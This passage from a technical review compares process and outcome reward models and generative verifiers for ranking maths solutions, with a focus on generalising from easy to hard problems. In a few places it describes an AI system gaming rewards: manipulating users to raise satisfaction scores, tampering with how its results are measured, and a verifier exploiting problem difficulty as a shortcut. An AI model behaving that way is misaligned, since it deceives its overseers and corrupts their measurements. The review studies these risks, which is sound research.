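| PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Both evaluators improved greatly on voting, but the PRM's lead over the ORM is only about nine of the 1,319 test problems. The figures for bad steps come from 200 solutions per method and depend heavily on whether one or both annotators had to object, so a gap of 0.9 points means little. Because they had so few marked solutions, Uesato and colleagues started the PRM from the trained ORM. The PRM had therefore already learned from final answers, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the two kinds of label. They also tested their models on the pre-algebra problems in MATH, without training on that dataset, and saw no clear difference by type of supervision. All the models got 60% to 70% of those problems wrong.

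Lightman and colleagues reached a different conclusion on MATH. Their large PRM, built on GPT-4, picked a correct solution for 78.2% of the MATH500 problems when choosing from 1,860 samples each. It did much better than the ORM and majority voting, and its lead grew with the number of samples. The ORM was only slightly better than voting. But the ORM was trained on 100 random samples per problem, roughly ten times as much data as the PRM, which was trained on solutions selected to expose its mistakes.

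To remove that difference, they ran a second experiment with much smaller models, using the large PRM in place of human labellers. They sampled between 1 and 200 solutions per problem and labelled the same solutions in three ways. The first method checked only the final answer. The second marked a solution correct only if the large PRM accepted every step. The third recorded the large PRM's verdict on each step up to the first mistake. They then used each resulting evaluator to choose from 500 solutions per problem. Step labels gave the best results at every training set size, and whole-solution labels from the large PRM came second, clearly ahead of final-answer checks.

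The ordering shows two separate benefits of careful marking. Whole-solution labels from the large PRM beat final-answer checks because they don't reward a right answer reached by bad reasoning. Step labels from the same model do better still, and the only information they add is where the error is. An outcome label of 0 doesn't identify which of perhaps ten steps was wrong. The error is especially hard to locate on difficult problems, where nearly every solution contains a mistake and another 0 adds little information. Lightman and colleagues think differences in scale explain the earlier tie, because in their own results a small amount of step supervision did about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision.

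Continuation labels, which are derived from final answers, also gave better rankings than final-answer labels, but by a smaller margin. Wang and colleagues trained an ORM and a PRM on the same pool of solutions and used each to choose from 256 samples from a 34-billion-parameter Llemma generator. On MATH500, the PRM reached 46.0%, majority voting 44.2% and the ORM 43.7%. On GSM8K, the PRM led the ORM by only 0.9 points. Step labels seem to matter more when solutions are longer, which would also help explain why Uesato and colleagues found so little difference on grade-school problems.

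Lightman and colleagues then tested their large evaluators on exams published after GPT-4's pretraining data was collected. These were the Advanced Placement (AP) exams in calculus, chemistry and physics, which American high-school students take for college credit, and the AMC 10 and 12 mathematics competitions. Choosing from 100 samples per question, the PRM got 72.9% right, the ORM 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%. (The text gives 224 questions, but the counts for the individual exams add up to 234.) The ORM beat voting overall only because of the AMC questions, where it scored 49.1% against 32.8%. It did worse than voting on all three AP exams, including calculus, where it scored 68.9% against 80.0%. The PRM beat voting on every exam.

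This is good evidence that step labels help an evaluator score unfamiliar material, but it doesn't test easy-to-hard transfer, because both evaluators had trained on MATH problems of every level and the exams mainly introduced new subjects. The PRM also beat the ORM at every level of difficulty on MATH500. On the easiest fifth of problems, the ORM got slightly worse as the number of samples grew, as Cobbe and colleagues' verifier had.

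### Training on easy labels only

When Sun and colleagues restricted both kinds of label to levels 1 to 3, most of the PRM's advantage disappeared. Evaluators trained on the easy part of PRM800K ranked solutions about equally well whether their labels covered steps or final answers, with PRMs slightly ahead on the hard problems. A third evaluator, the outcome and process reward model (OPRM), trained on both sets of labels and clearly beat the other two. It judges each step as a PRM does and then judges the whole solution at the end.

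The gap may be smaller because Sun and colleagues trained the PRM on PRM800K, whose solutions came from GPT-4, then used it to judge solutions from Llemma, a much weaker model that writes differently. The ORM had no such mismatch because it was trained on Llemma's own solutions. Locating errors may also matter less on easy problems, where more solutions are correct and each has fewer places to go wrong. The experiment doesn't separate these two effects.

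The OPRM's advantage didn't carry over to the Math-Shepherd labels, where adding outcome examples didn't significantly improve results. Sun and colleagues suggest this is because those step labels already come from final answers. A continuation label estimates the chance of reaching the right answer from a given point, which is also what an ORM learns to predict. Human annotators instead mark whether a step is valid, so step and outcome labels complement each other only when people have marked the steps.

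Sun and colleagues also measured how accurately the three 7-billion-parameter evaluators judged steps and outcomes. They tested step judgements on human-marked steps from the PRM800K test data, and outcome judgements on Llemma solutions to MATH500 problems, marked by final answer. Both samples had equal numbers of right and wrong items, so guessing would score 50%.

| Evaluator | Step accuracy | Outcome accuracy |
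|---|---|---|
| ORM | 64.3% | 71.7% |
| PRM | 80.4% | 63.5% |
| OPRM | 79.8% | 74.4% |

The published table labels the second row "ORM" as well, but the text shows that it is the PRM. Each single-label evaluator was better at the task it was trained on. The OPRM was nearly as good as the PRM on steps and better than the ORM on outcomes. The figures combine all difficulty levels, so they don't show how accurate the evaluators were on hard problems.

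The PRM was 8 points less accurate than the ORM at judging outcomes but ranked solutions just as well, possibly because the accuracy test pools solutions to different problems, while ranking only compares solutions to the same problem. A PRM that gives low scores to every solution to a long problem would lose accuracy in the pooled test but could still rank the best solution first. Sun and colleagues warn that an evaluator with better step accuracy isn't necessarily more useful to a generator.

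### Why outcome labels transfer at all

Uesato and colleagues compared their ORM's predictions with both kinds of label on human-marked solutions. The predictions agreed with the step labels 85% of the time and with the final-answer labels 77% of the time, even though the ORM had trained on final-answer labels. This is encouraging because an ORM isn't told which steps are valid, so it might have learned surface features of correct solutions to easy problems and failed on hard ones.

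The way the labels work could explain part of this. When a solution starts well and fails later, its early steps have a step label of 1 and an outcome label of 0. An evaluator given only the good opening has no evidence of the later failure, so it will give a high score, which matches the step label. But Uesato and colleagues found similar results when they looked only at the last step, where the evaluator is given the whole solution.

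Their explanation is that learning to spot a bad step is easier than learning to work out the answer. To predict whether 49 is the right answer to the kennel problem, an evaluator could solve the problem internally and compare, or it could detect that the second line multiplies dogs by days and leaves out the food. If training favours the second strategy, the ORM becomes a rough step checker without being trained on step labels. Like any step checker, it can then generalise to hard problems because many of their steps resemble steps in easy ones. The earlier table also supports this explanation. Among solutions with right answers, ranking by the ORM cut the share with a bad step from 11.4% to 4.4%, whereas an evaluator that only predicted answers would have no basis for favouring solutions with sound steps.

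Sun and colleagues repeated the comparison on MATH, with evaluators trained on PRM800K and on MetaMath, and again found that the ORM's predictions agreed more with the PRM's than with the final-answer labels. They concluded that easy-to-hard generalisation doesn't depend on explicit step labels. However, their ORM judged only 64.3% of steps correctly in the balanced sample, against 80.4% for the PRM. High agreement is easier to reach on ordinary solutions, where most steps are right, than on a sample where half are wrong.

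Mathematics may also be unusually well suited to labelling by final answer, because bad reasoning seldom leads to the exact right number. Uesato and colleagues caution that in other fields a bad process can produce a good-looking result. They give the example of an assistant that raises its users' reported satisfaction by manipulating them. An evaluator trained on those outcomes would learn to score the manipulation highly.

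### How good are automatic step labels?

Zhang and colleagues, at Alibaba, compared sources of step labels by training the same 7-billion-parameter model on four datasets. Two used continuation labels: the original Math-Shepherd data and a newer set of 860,000 solutions by stronger Qwen models. The third used the same 860,000 solutions, but the model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judged each step directly. The fourth was PRM800K. They tested the evaluators on ProcessBench, where the task is to find the first wrong step in a solution. The scores below are the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and on sound ones, and the problems get harder from left to right.

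| Source of step labels | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations, Math-Shepherd | 62.5 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 | 28.9 |
| Continuations, newer data | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| Model judge | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| Human markers | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

The newer continuation labels produced the best evaluator for grade-school problems but one of the worst for olympiad problems. Human labels generalised best to harder problems, although they covered only MATH problems and were the smallest dataset. On Omni-MATH, the continuation-trained evaluator that used Math-Shepherd data approved nearly everything, accepting 95% of sound solutions but finding the first error in only 4% of flawed ones. The one trained on newer continuation data found the first error in 12% of flawed solutions and rejected almost half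 of the sound ones.

Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the fact that continuations measure the chance of still reaching the right answer, which depends on the completer as well as on whether the step is valid. An evaluator trained on such labels learns to predict success, and its predictions may be badly off outside the range of problems it was trained on. This is a serious weakness if the aim is to train on easy problems and judge hard ones, even though the easy labels may be fairly accurate.

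Yet the order nearly reversed when the evaluators had to choose the best of eight solutions. Averaged over seven test sets, the newer continuation labels scored 65.9%, the judge 65.3%, human labels 64.9% and Math-Shepherd 64.3%. Majority voting beat them all with 66.2%. The differences are small, and Zhang and colleagues point out that the test gives full credit for choosing a solution with bad reasoning and a right answer, so it can overrate an evaluator that misses bad steps.

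It may also matter who wrote the training solutions. The leading dataset and the test both contained solutions by Qwen models. Wang and colleagues also found that their continuation labels beat PRM800K for ranking solutions by Llama models. They attributed this partly to their larger dataset and partly to GPT-4 having written the PRM800K solutions. Anyone paying for step labels should therefore get them for solutions by the generator that the evaluator will judge.

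Combining two flawed sources of labels worked better than using either alone. Zhang and colleagues kept only the solutions where the continuations and the judge agreed on the first error's location. About 40% of the 860,000 solutions remained, and training on them worked as well as training on all the judge's labels. In a larger run, hard labels clearly beat soft ones after filtering, and counting a step as correct if any of eight continuations succeeded worked best. Stricter thresholds made the evaluator worse, probably because they mark many valid steps as wrong on problems the completer often fails to solve.

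The final 7-billion-parameter evaluator, built with this filter, averaged 73.5 on ProcessBench, above the 56.5 for the one trained on human labels. It reached 67.6% when choosing from eight solutions, finally beating majority voting. So automatic labels can outdo an older human-marked dataset. But this result doesn't show transfer from easy supervision, because the training problems weren't restricted to easy ones and the judge may have learned from hard mathematics during its own training. Using such a judge in an easy-to-hard experiment brings in outside knowledge of hard problems, even if it marks only easy ones.

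### Cheaper step labels

More recent work tries to label steps without the continuations. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (Lee, Hong and Lee, 2026) measures how much a step changes the log-probability a model gives to the correct answer, then subtracts the average change for several plausible wrong answers. Suppose a step in the kennel problem raises the probability of the correct answer, 147, from 0.2 to 0.6 and lowers that of a single wrong answer, 175, from 0.3 to 0.1. The label is then log(0.6/0.2) − log(0.1/0.3), or about 2.2, before rescaling.

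On a sample of 10,000 solutions, labelling this way took 84% less time than generating eight continuations per step and used 98% fewer tokens (the word fragments a model writes one at a time). A 4-billion-parameter evaluator trained on 80,000 solutions labelled this way averaged 34.6 on ProcessBench, against 27.7 for one trained on continuation labels for the same solutions. When the labels left out the wrong answers and used only the change in the correct answer's probability, the evaluator was worse than chance at telling good steps from bad.

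Lee and colleagues still need an answer key, and they left out extremely difficult problems because all the step labels for those problems fell to zero. Neither limitation is an obstacle when only easy problems need labels. The low scores are more concerning because they are far below what Zhang and colleagues got from human labels, though with a different base model and dataset.

In October 2026, Deng, Liu and colleagues also did without an answer key in *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision*. They used a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many specialised sub-networks, called experts. Steps tend to be more reliable when the router strongly prefers the experts it picks and when that preference stays steady. They used the strength and steadiness of this preference to compute a confidence score for each step, then trained a separate evaluator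 to predict that score.

In the test, the evaluator picked the weakest step in a solution and the generator rewrote everything from there. Across five generators and six benchmarks, this evaluator did at least as well as those trained on continuation labels or on the labels of Lee and colleagues, with average gains of 1.4 to 1.7 points over the better of the two. This doesn't show that it could rank solutions. The method rescales each quantity within a single solution, so even a solution with no mistakes has relatively strong and weak steps. The labels are therefore of little use for judging which of two solutions is better. They also record a model's confidence, which can be high even when the model is wrong.

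### When step labels are worth their cost

Final-answer labels are the sensible starting point for easy problems with definite answers. They take so little effort to produce that a researcher can label dozens of solutions per problem, and under the easy-only split, evaluators trained on them ranked hard solutions almost as well as evaluators trained on human step labels. A project that only needs to choose better among sampled solutions may need no other labels.

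Human step labels are worth collecting when the evaluator has to find errors as well as rank solutions, or when it will face problems much harder than those it trained on. The ProcessBench results are the strongest evidence for this, because human labels had the largest advantage over continuation labels on the olympiad problems. Human step labels are best used in addition to outcome labels, as in the OPRM, and collected for wrong solutions that the current evaluator scores highly. The evidence is still indirect, because none of these experiments compared human and automatic labels on the same solutions with training confined to easy problems.

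Step labels are nearly necessary where no program can check the result. A proof has no final number to compare, so a person must read every step even to give it an outcome label, and recording where it fails adds little work. Uesato and colleagues similarly argue that outcome feedback suits tasks with a reliable and complete measure of success, and process feedback suits the rest. They also argue that process feedback is safer, because judging each action on its merits gives a system no reward for influencing later feedback, whereas rewarding final results can encourage it to tamper with how people measure them.

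People can label the steps of a solution only if they understand them. An automated search, for example, can find a good computer-chip layout by a route that no engineer could assess move by move. People can label the steps of easy solutions because they can, by definition, follow them. But the evaluator then has to apply what it learned from those steps to harder solutions, whose reasoning the labellers might not have been able to follow.

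## Choosing between an evaluator that scores and one that writes out its checks

Most of the evaluators described so far read a solution and return a number. An evaluator can also write out a check in words before giving its verdict. These generative verifiers have generalised better from grade-school problems to competition problems. However, writing a check can take more computation than writing the solution did, and that computation could instead be used to generate more solutions.

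### How each design produces a score

To build a classifier, researchers take a language model and replace the part that predicts the next token with a small layer that outputs one number. The model reads problem x and solution y once and condenses them into a list of numbers called a hidden representation. The new layer turns this into a single value z, and the score is:

r(x, y) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

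A z of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and a z of 2 gives 0.88.

Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, left the language model intact. In their simplest version, they add the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" after the solution and use the probability of "Yes" as the score. In the fuller version, the model first writes a check v that goes through the solution line by line, and then answers the question. Because the model samples its checks, two checks of the same solution can disagree, so the final score is an average over K of them:

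r(x, y) = (1/K) Σᵢ P(Yes | x, y, vᵢ), for i = 1 to K

Suppose the model checks the incorrect kennel solution four times. In three checks, it identifies that the second line leaves out the food and gives "Yes" a probability of 0.1. In the fourth, it misses the error and gives "Yes" a probability of 0.9. The solution's score is the average, 0.3. Zhang and colleagues used 32 checks per solution.

The verifier learns by imitating text, so it can learn to check and to solve at the same time. If L(checks) is the usual loss for predicting the next token of a written check and its verdict, and L(solutions) is the same loss on correct solutions, the joint loss is:

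L = L(checks) + λ L(solutions)

Zhang and colleagues set λ to 1/4 for grade-school mathematics. Including the solutions improved the verifier's checking on every task they tried, but including too many made it worse. Learning to check also improved the model's own solutions, as measured by pass@n.

Gemini 1.0 Pro, a Google model, wrote the checks for training. Asking it only to check a solution and keeping the checks with the right verdict worked poorly, because guessing gives the right verdict half the time. Zhang and colleagues therefore gave Gemini a reference solution as well, which could be any solution that reached the correct answer, and this made errors easier to find. They discarded checks whose verdict disagreed with the final-answer label, and dropped a solution altogether unless more than half of its checks agreed. They did not give the verifier the reference solutions, either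 in training or afterwards. The method therefore suits easy-to-hard training, since only the easy problems need a known answer.

### From grade-school problems to competition problems

Zhang and colleagues trained verifiers on about 7,200 GSM8K problems, with up to 16 correct and 16 incorrect solutions to each. They used a 9-billion-parameter verifier, built on Gemma 2, to choose among Gemini 1.0 Pro's 32 solutions to each MATH500 problem. Gemini solved 28% of the problems with a single answer, and choosing with the verifier raised this to 44.6%. The jump in difficulty from GSM8K to MATH500 is much larger than in Sun and colleagues' experiment, where both the easy and the hard problems came from MATH.

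The generative verifier also beat majority voting, and it matched the classifier's best-of-32 accuracy with about five solutions per problem, 6.4 times fewer. The version that answered "Yes" or "No" without a written check was about as good as the classifier or slightly better, so most of the improvement came from writing out the check rather than from turning the score into a word.

When Zhang and colleagues prompted Gemini to check the solutions, again with 32 checks each, it did worse than the trained Gemma verifiers, which suggests that Gemma didn't merely pick up Gemini's ability to check. Pretraining is harder to rule out as an explanation, since Gemma's pretraining data probably included plenty of competition mathematics. But the classifier started from the same model, so pretraining doesn't explain why written checks did better.

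A cleaner test used two word puzzles, sorting words alphabetically and joining the last letters of a list of words. The verifiers were trained on error-free checks, written by a program, for lists of two to four words, then tested on lists of five or six. The share of puzzles solved rose from 5% to 45.3%, close to what a perfect verifier would have achieved with the same solutions, so with accurate training checks the skill carried over almost completely to longer problems.

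The same grade-school verifiers also ranked answers to mathematics questions from MMLU. The table shows the percentage solved.

| MMLU subject | Written checks | Classifier | Lead over classifier | Single answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 91.1 | 90.6 | 0.5 | 80.1 |
| High-school mathematics | 76.1 | 74.8 | 1.3 | 52.2 |
| College mathematics | 56.1 | 53.0 | 3.1 | 47.6 |
| Abstract algebra | 53.5 | 50.0 | 3.5 | 37.9 |

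The lead grows as the subjects move further from grade-school arithmetic, as one would expect if written checks transfer better. But MMLU has only about 100 questions in each of the last two subjects, so those leads come to three or four questions. The classifier also transferred well. In abstract algebra, it improved on a single answer by 12.1 points, compared with 15.6 for the written checks.

### An error that the classifier missed

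One of the MATH problems gives a line as (x, y) = (8, −1) + t(2, 3) and asks for its equation in the form y = mx + b. The solution correctly writes x = 8 + 2t and y = −1 + 3t, and then t = (x − 8)/2. It substitutes this into the equation for y:

y = −1 + 3(x − 8)/2 = (3/2)x − 23/2

The last step is wrong. Expanding the bracket gives −1 + (3/2)x − 12, so the constant should be −13. The classifier gave the solution a score of 0.827. In one check, the generative verifier redid the expansion, got −13, marked the step as wrong and answered "No". Its average score over 32 checks was 0.438, which suggests that many of the other checks missed the mistake.

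In another example, a solution replaces √(2.5² − 0.7²) with 2.5 − 0.7. The classifier scored it 0.9993, while the verifier that writes out its checks calculated √5.76 = 2.4 and rejected the solution. Grade-school word problems rarely involve square roots, so this verifier was probably using something it learned before training on GSM8K. This may explain why it transfers better. When a hard problem contains a kind of step that the easy ones lack, a model that writes out its checks can try the step itself, whereas a classifier has to recognise the error in a single reading.

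The written reasoning isn't always sound, even in these examples, which Zhang and colleagues picked to show the method working. One check correctly rejects a solution that simplifies √53 to 9, but its stated reason is that √53 is a prime number, when in fact 53 is. A correct verdict can therefore come with a wrong explanation, which matters if people plan to rely on the explanation.

### Why a generator's own probabilities make a poor score

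Researchers can also get a score from a generator without adding a new layer or asking it a question. An implicit reward model compares the probability that the trained model π gives to a solution with the probability that the original model π₀ gave it:

r(x, y) = β ln[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

Here β is a fixed positive number. An explicit reward model is a classifier of the kind described above, with a separate layer for the score. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues investigated why implicit models tend to generalise worse than explicit ones, even with the same starting model, data and loss.

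Razin and colleagues ruled out one suspected reason, that an implicit model has to learn to write correct solutions as well as recognise them. They tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. These are hard to find but easy to check. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model in both ways and measured how often it scored the valid cycle in a pair above the invalid one. On new networks, the implicit model did so for 99.3% of pairs and the explicit one for 98.0%, although the implicit model could not produce a single valid cycle.

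Their explanation is that implicit models depend too heavily on exact wording. Training raises the probability of the tokens in a good response, which can lower the probability of a paraphrase. An explicit model scores the hidden representation, which tends to be similar for texts with similar meanings. In a test where the good responses agreed with a statement and the bad ones disagreed, both kinds of model had 100% accuracy on the original wording. On paraphrases, the explicit models stayed at 100%, while the implicit ones fell to about 2%, nearly always preferring the wrong response.

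The results on real data were more mixed. After training on one set of mathematics solutions, explicit models scored 98.8% on a different set, while implicit ones scored 51.5%, barely above guessing. But after training on general chat, implicit models did better on mathematics and code, scoring 72.0% against 62.1% for explicit ones. Moving from easy to hard mathematics is more like the first case, because the subject stays the same while the wording and notation change. Neither dataset was split by difficulty, so this is only indirect evidence against using implicit models for easy-to-hard work. Razin and colleagues found that verifiers that use the probability of "Yes" as their score behaved like explicit models, so producing text does not in itself give generative verifiers this weakness.

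### Training evaluators to reason before judging

Zhang and colleagues' verifier imitates checks that another model wrote, so its training depends on the quality of those checks. Reinforcement learning removes this dependence by letting the verifier write its own check and rewarding it when the verdict is right. Shi and Jin (2025) trained Heimdall, a verifier at ByteDance, this way, with a reward of 1 if the verdict matched the final-answer label and −1 if it didn't. Its accuracy at judging solutions to the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) rose from 62.5% to 94.5%, and its checks grew longer as it improved. Taking a majority vote over many checks raised accuracy to about 97.5% on that exam and 96.0% on the 2025 exam. The 2025 result is the fairer test, because Shi and Jin had used the 2024 exam to decide which version of the model to keep.

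They left out every training problem for which the sampled solutions were all right or all wrong. If those problems are included, a verifier can earn reward by recognising how hard a problem is, then approving every solution to easy problems and rejecting every solution to hard ones. Accuracy was lower when they kept these problems in, and the gap widened as training went on. Leaving them out matters for easy-to-hard work because a verifier that had learned this shortcut would reject every solution to a hard problem, and so couldn't rank them.

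*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) uses the same kind of reward to train a model to judge its own solutions. In *GRAM-R²*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) instead had a separate model write reasons for known preferences between pairs of responses, and the evaluator then labelled further pairs and trained on them. They compared this evaluator with a classifier and a generative evaluator that didn't write out its reasoning, all built on the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model and the same human-labelled data. On the mathematics part of RM-Bench, a test for reward models, the classifier scored 78.3%, the generative evaluator 81.1%, and the reasoning evaluator 89.8%. On the chat part, the reasoning evaluator beat the generative one by only 1.2 points. Written reasoning seems to help most on problems that have to be worked out, though the reasoning evaluator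 had also trained on 1.5 million extra unlabelled pairs.

Neither Heimdall nor GRAM-R² was trained only on easy problems. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (Singhi, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) separates training difficulty from test difficulty most clearly. Singhi and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama verifier to imitate GPT-4o's checks of solutions to MATH problems, then tested it on AIME 2024. With enough computation, it achieved almost double the success rate of majority voting. Within MATH, it also helped more on level 5 than on level 1, with relative gains over voting of up to 30%. These results support transfer to harder problems, but AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so almost doubling the score could mean just a few more correct answers. Singhi and colleagues also didn't train a verifier on AIME-level problems for comparison, so the experiment doesn't measure how much accuracy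 the verifier lost by training on easier ones.

### What the checks cost

Singhi and colleagues measured cost in units of one written solution. If the generator writes S solutions, the verifier writes V checks of each, and a check is λ times as long as a solution (a different λ from the one in the training loss), then the total is:

C = S(1 + λV)

Their trained verifier's checks could be twice as long as a solution, so λ was 2. Generating one solution and checking it 32 times therefore takes as much compute as generating 65 solutions without checks. Comparisons that count only solutions leave out the compute spent on checking. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, for example, the evaluator that wrote checks matched the classifier's best-of-32 result with five solutions, but it wrote 160 checks, while the classifier read each of its 32 solutions once.

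With equal computation, majority voting did better than the verifier at most budgets. On MATH, the verifier needed 8 times as much computation to match voting, and 128 times as much to improve on voting's best result by 3.8%. Singhi and colleagues used a sample of 128 problems, so that improvement amounts to about five problems at most. On AIME, the verifier needed 256 times as much computation to almost double voting's result. Training the verifier still helped, because a model trained to check needed up to 16 times less computation than the same model only prompted to check. As budgets grew, it was best to increase the number of both solutions and checks, but to increase solutions faster.

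A classifier needs much less computation than an evaluator that writes out its checks. Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, compared a 1.5-billion-parameter classifier with Heimdall, which has 32 billion parameters. The table shows the average computation and time each needs to evaluate 32 solutions to a problem from AIME 2025. Computation is in FLOPs (basic arithmetic operations), and times are for one Nvidia H100 chip.

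| Task | FLOPs | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Write the 32 solutions | 2.0 × 10¹⁶ | 24 minutes |
| Score each with the classifier | 4.1 × 10¹⁴ | 1.7 seconds |
| Check each twice with Heimdall | about 6.2 × 10¹⁶ | 57 minutes |

Even one Heimdall check per solution took about 76 times as much computation as the classifier. Much of that gap comes from size, since Heimdall has about 20 times as many parameters, so a small generative verifier would narrow it. The difference in time is even larger because a model can read a solution all at once but has to write its check one token at a time.

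Choosing the solution the classifier scored highest out of 32 solved 60.8% of the AIME 2025 problems, compared with 66.6% for majority voting. Using the classifier's scores to weight the votes solved 68.8% and took only 2% more computation than voting alone. This combination beat Heimdall's checks at any compute budget below about 2.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs, roughly the computation needed to write 32 solutions. However, the classifier was trained on olympiad problems, so the experiment didn't test whether one trained on easy problems would do as well.

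Scores that take little compute don't always improve accuracy. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) weighted 25 votes by a verifier's scores, using almost no extra tokens. Accuracy rose from 38.5% to 40.0% on olympiad problems but fell slightly on average across five benchmarks, from 55.5% to 55.0%.

Written checks become worthwhile once extra solutions stop helping. Singhi and colleagues found that voting on MATH levelled off at around 128 solutions, after which extra compute was useful only for checking. Shi and Jin reached 83.3% on AIME 2025 with many solutions and many checks of each, using the same generator as Montgomery and colleagues. For most purposes, a sensible policy is to start with a classifier and weighted voting, and to use written checks only when the leading answers have similar vote totals or the problems are much harder than those the evaluator was trained on.

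### When checking turns into solving again

Evaluators are useful because checking is supposed to be easier than solving, but a verifier that writes at length may solve the problem again and compare answers. Suppose it ignores everything in the proposed solution except the final answer. If it finds the right answer 20% of the time, it will approve only 20% of correct solutions. If it makes one particular mistake 30% of the time, it will approve 30% of the solutions that make that mistake. Averaging over many checks would then rank the wrong answer first. Majority voting over the verifier's own solutions would make the same error and use less compute.

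Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, found that this happens to some extent. They prompted 15 language models, without training them for the task, to check one another's solutions to 2,347 mathematics problems and to questions in other subjects. The models tended to write their own solution for comparison, and they approved fewer of the correct solutions as problems got harder. Their ability to reject wrong solutions showed no clear trend. A verifier that solves the problem again would behave similarly, because its own mistakes make it reject correct answers, but it can still reject wrong ones since two wrong answers often differ. On hard problems, the verifier had made a mistake in its own answer in 39.1% of the cases where it rejected a correct solution.

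Most wrong rejections don't involve such a mistake, so solving the problem again is only part of the explanation. The AIME result from Singhi and colleagues also suggests that written checks do more than this. Voting had already levelled off there, so extra votes should have added little, but the checks nearly doubled the success rate of voting. Part of that gain could come from skills the verifier learned from GPT-4o's checks.

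A verifier can also redo individual steps without solving the whole problem. In the line example, the generator's solution already used the method of solving for t and substituting, so the verifier only had to expand a bracket. It didn't have to find a method, which is often the hard part.

Some problems allow an even easier test. Shi and Jin noticed that Heimdall sometimes worked backwards, checking whether a conclusion fitted the problem's conditions. The line in the example passes through (8, −1), so x = 8 should give y = −1. The proposed equation gives 12 − 11.5 = 0.5, which proves it wrong without finding the faulty step. The correct equation gives 12 − 13 = −1. This check keeps the full advantage of checking over solving, but it works only when the problem supplies conditions that are easy to test.

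Easy training problems may not teach a verifier to use these methods. If it can solve nearly all the problems itself, it can get nearly full reward by comparing its answers with the ones it is checking. Reinforcement learning will then strengthen that approach, which fails on problems the verifier can't solve. Training on problems that people can label reliably but the verifier often gets wrong might help, though none of these experiments tests this.

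Stronger generators make errors that are harder to detect, whether the evaluator scores solutions or writes out its checks. Zhou and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models often contradict themselves or make obvious slips, while strong ones tend to carry an early mistake through consistently. An evaluator trained on a weak generator's errors could therefore miss most of a stronger generator's errors, even on problems of the same difficulty.

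## Ranking candidate solutions to hard problems

Once the evaluator is trained, the generator writes n solutions to each hard problem, the evaluator scores them, and a rule uses the scores to choose a single answer. Sun and colleagues did this with up to 1,024 solutions per problem, using generators and evaluators trained only on levels 1 to 3.

### Combining step scores

Users of a PRM usually combine its step scores by taking their minimum, product or mean, or by keeping only the last one. The table applies these rules to three solutions with invented scores.

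| Solution | Minimum | Product | Mean | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five steps, all scored 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Five steps, the third scored 0.30 and the rest 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| Twenty steps, all scored 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.36 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Averaging the step scores largely hides a single bad step. Using only the last step's score hides it completely unless the evaluator also marks down the steps that follow an error. Multiplying the scores gives longer solutions lower totals, so a correct twenty-step solution can score close to a five-step solution with an obvious mistake. This harms the ranking mainly when a correct solution is much longer than an incorrect one to the same problem.

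Sun and colleagues tried these four rules and three others. The product worked well with weighted voting and the minimum with best-of-n, so they used those pairs in their main experiments. They don't explain the difference, but one likely reason is that in weighted voting the correct answer often has to outweigh many wrong solutions that share an answer, and the product gives a score near zero to any solution with several doubtful steps. Best-of-n uses only the top-scoring solution, and the product would favour short ones.

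Ranking solutions by their last step's score worked poorly for PRMs trained on human step labels but much better for OPRMs and for PRMs trained on continuation labels. This fits the way the models were trained, since the last score from an OPRM or a continuation-trained PRM reflects whether the answer is right. A PRM trained on human labels has seen few steps after a mistake, because annotators mostly stopped labelling at the first one.

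### How scores overturn a vote

The robot in the hallway problem moves at 1,000 / 2.5 = 400 metres an hour, so it covers 10 metres in 90 seconds, which is one fortieth of an hour. The more common answer was 36, and the solution Sun and colleagues print for it sets 1/2.5 equal to x/90.

| Answer | Votes | Sum of scores | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 139 | 11.3 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 99 | 23.7 | 0.24 |

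The wrong answer had 1.4 times as many votes, so the right one needed an average score more than 1.4 times as high to win, and its average was 2.9 times as high. The evaluator gave even the right solutions a low average score, but weighted voting depends only on relative scores.

The second example from Sun and colleagues asks how many sides a regular polygon has if each interior angle is 6.5 times the exterior angle. The answer is 15, but 132 solutions gave 0 and 94 gave 15. The solution they show for 0 misused the formula for the sum of the interior angles and concluded that no such polygon exists. The scores came to 0.03 for answer 0 and 17.3 for answer 15.

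With enough samples, the outcome of a weighted vote stops depending on luck. *Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) shows that the accuracy of weighted voting converges to a limit set only by the generator and the reward model. If P(a) is the share of solutions that end in answer a, and r̄(a) is their average score, the vote settles on the answer with the largest value of:

P(a) × r̄(a)

The paper concludes that this limit is higher than that of majority voting as long as the reward model gives correct solutions higher scores on average. That doesn't guarantee the right answer to any particular problem. If 5% of solutions are right and 30% share the same mistake, the right ones need an average score more than six times that of the wrong ones. This ratio rises as right solutions become rarer, so the evaluator has to separate right from wrong solutions more sharply on hard problems.

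### Why weighted voting did better than best-of-n

Sun and colleagues found that weighted voting did better than best-of-n, whereas Lightman and colleagues and Uesato and colleagues had found little difference. Sun and colleagues suspect that their evaluators were less reliable because they were built on a weaker model and used on difficult problems. Best-of-n is more sensitive to unreliable scores because one badly overrated solution is enough to decide the answer.

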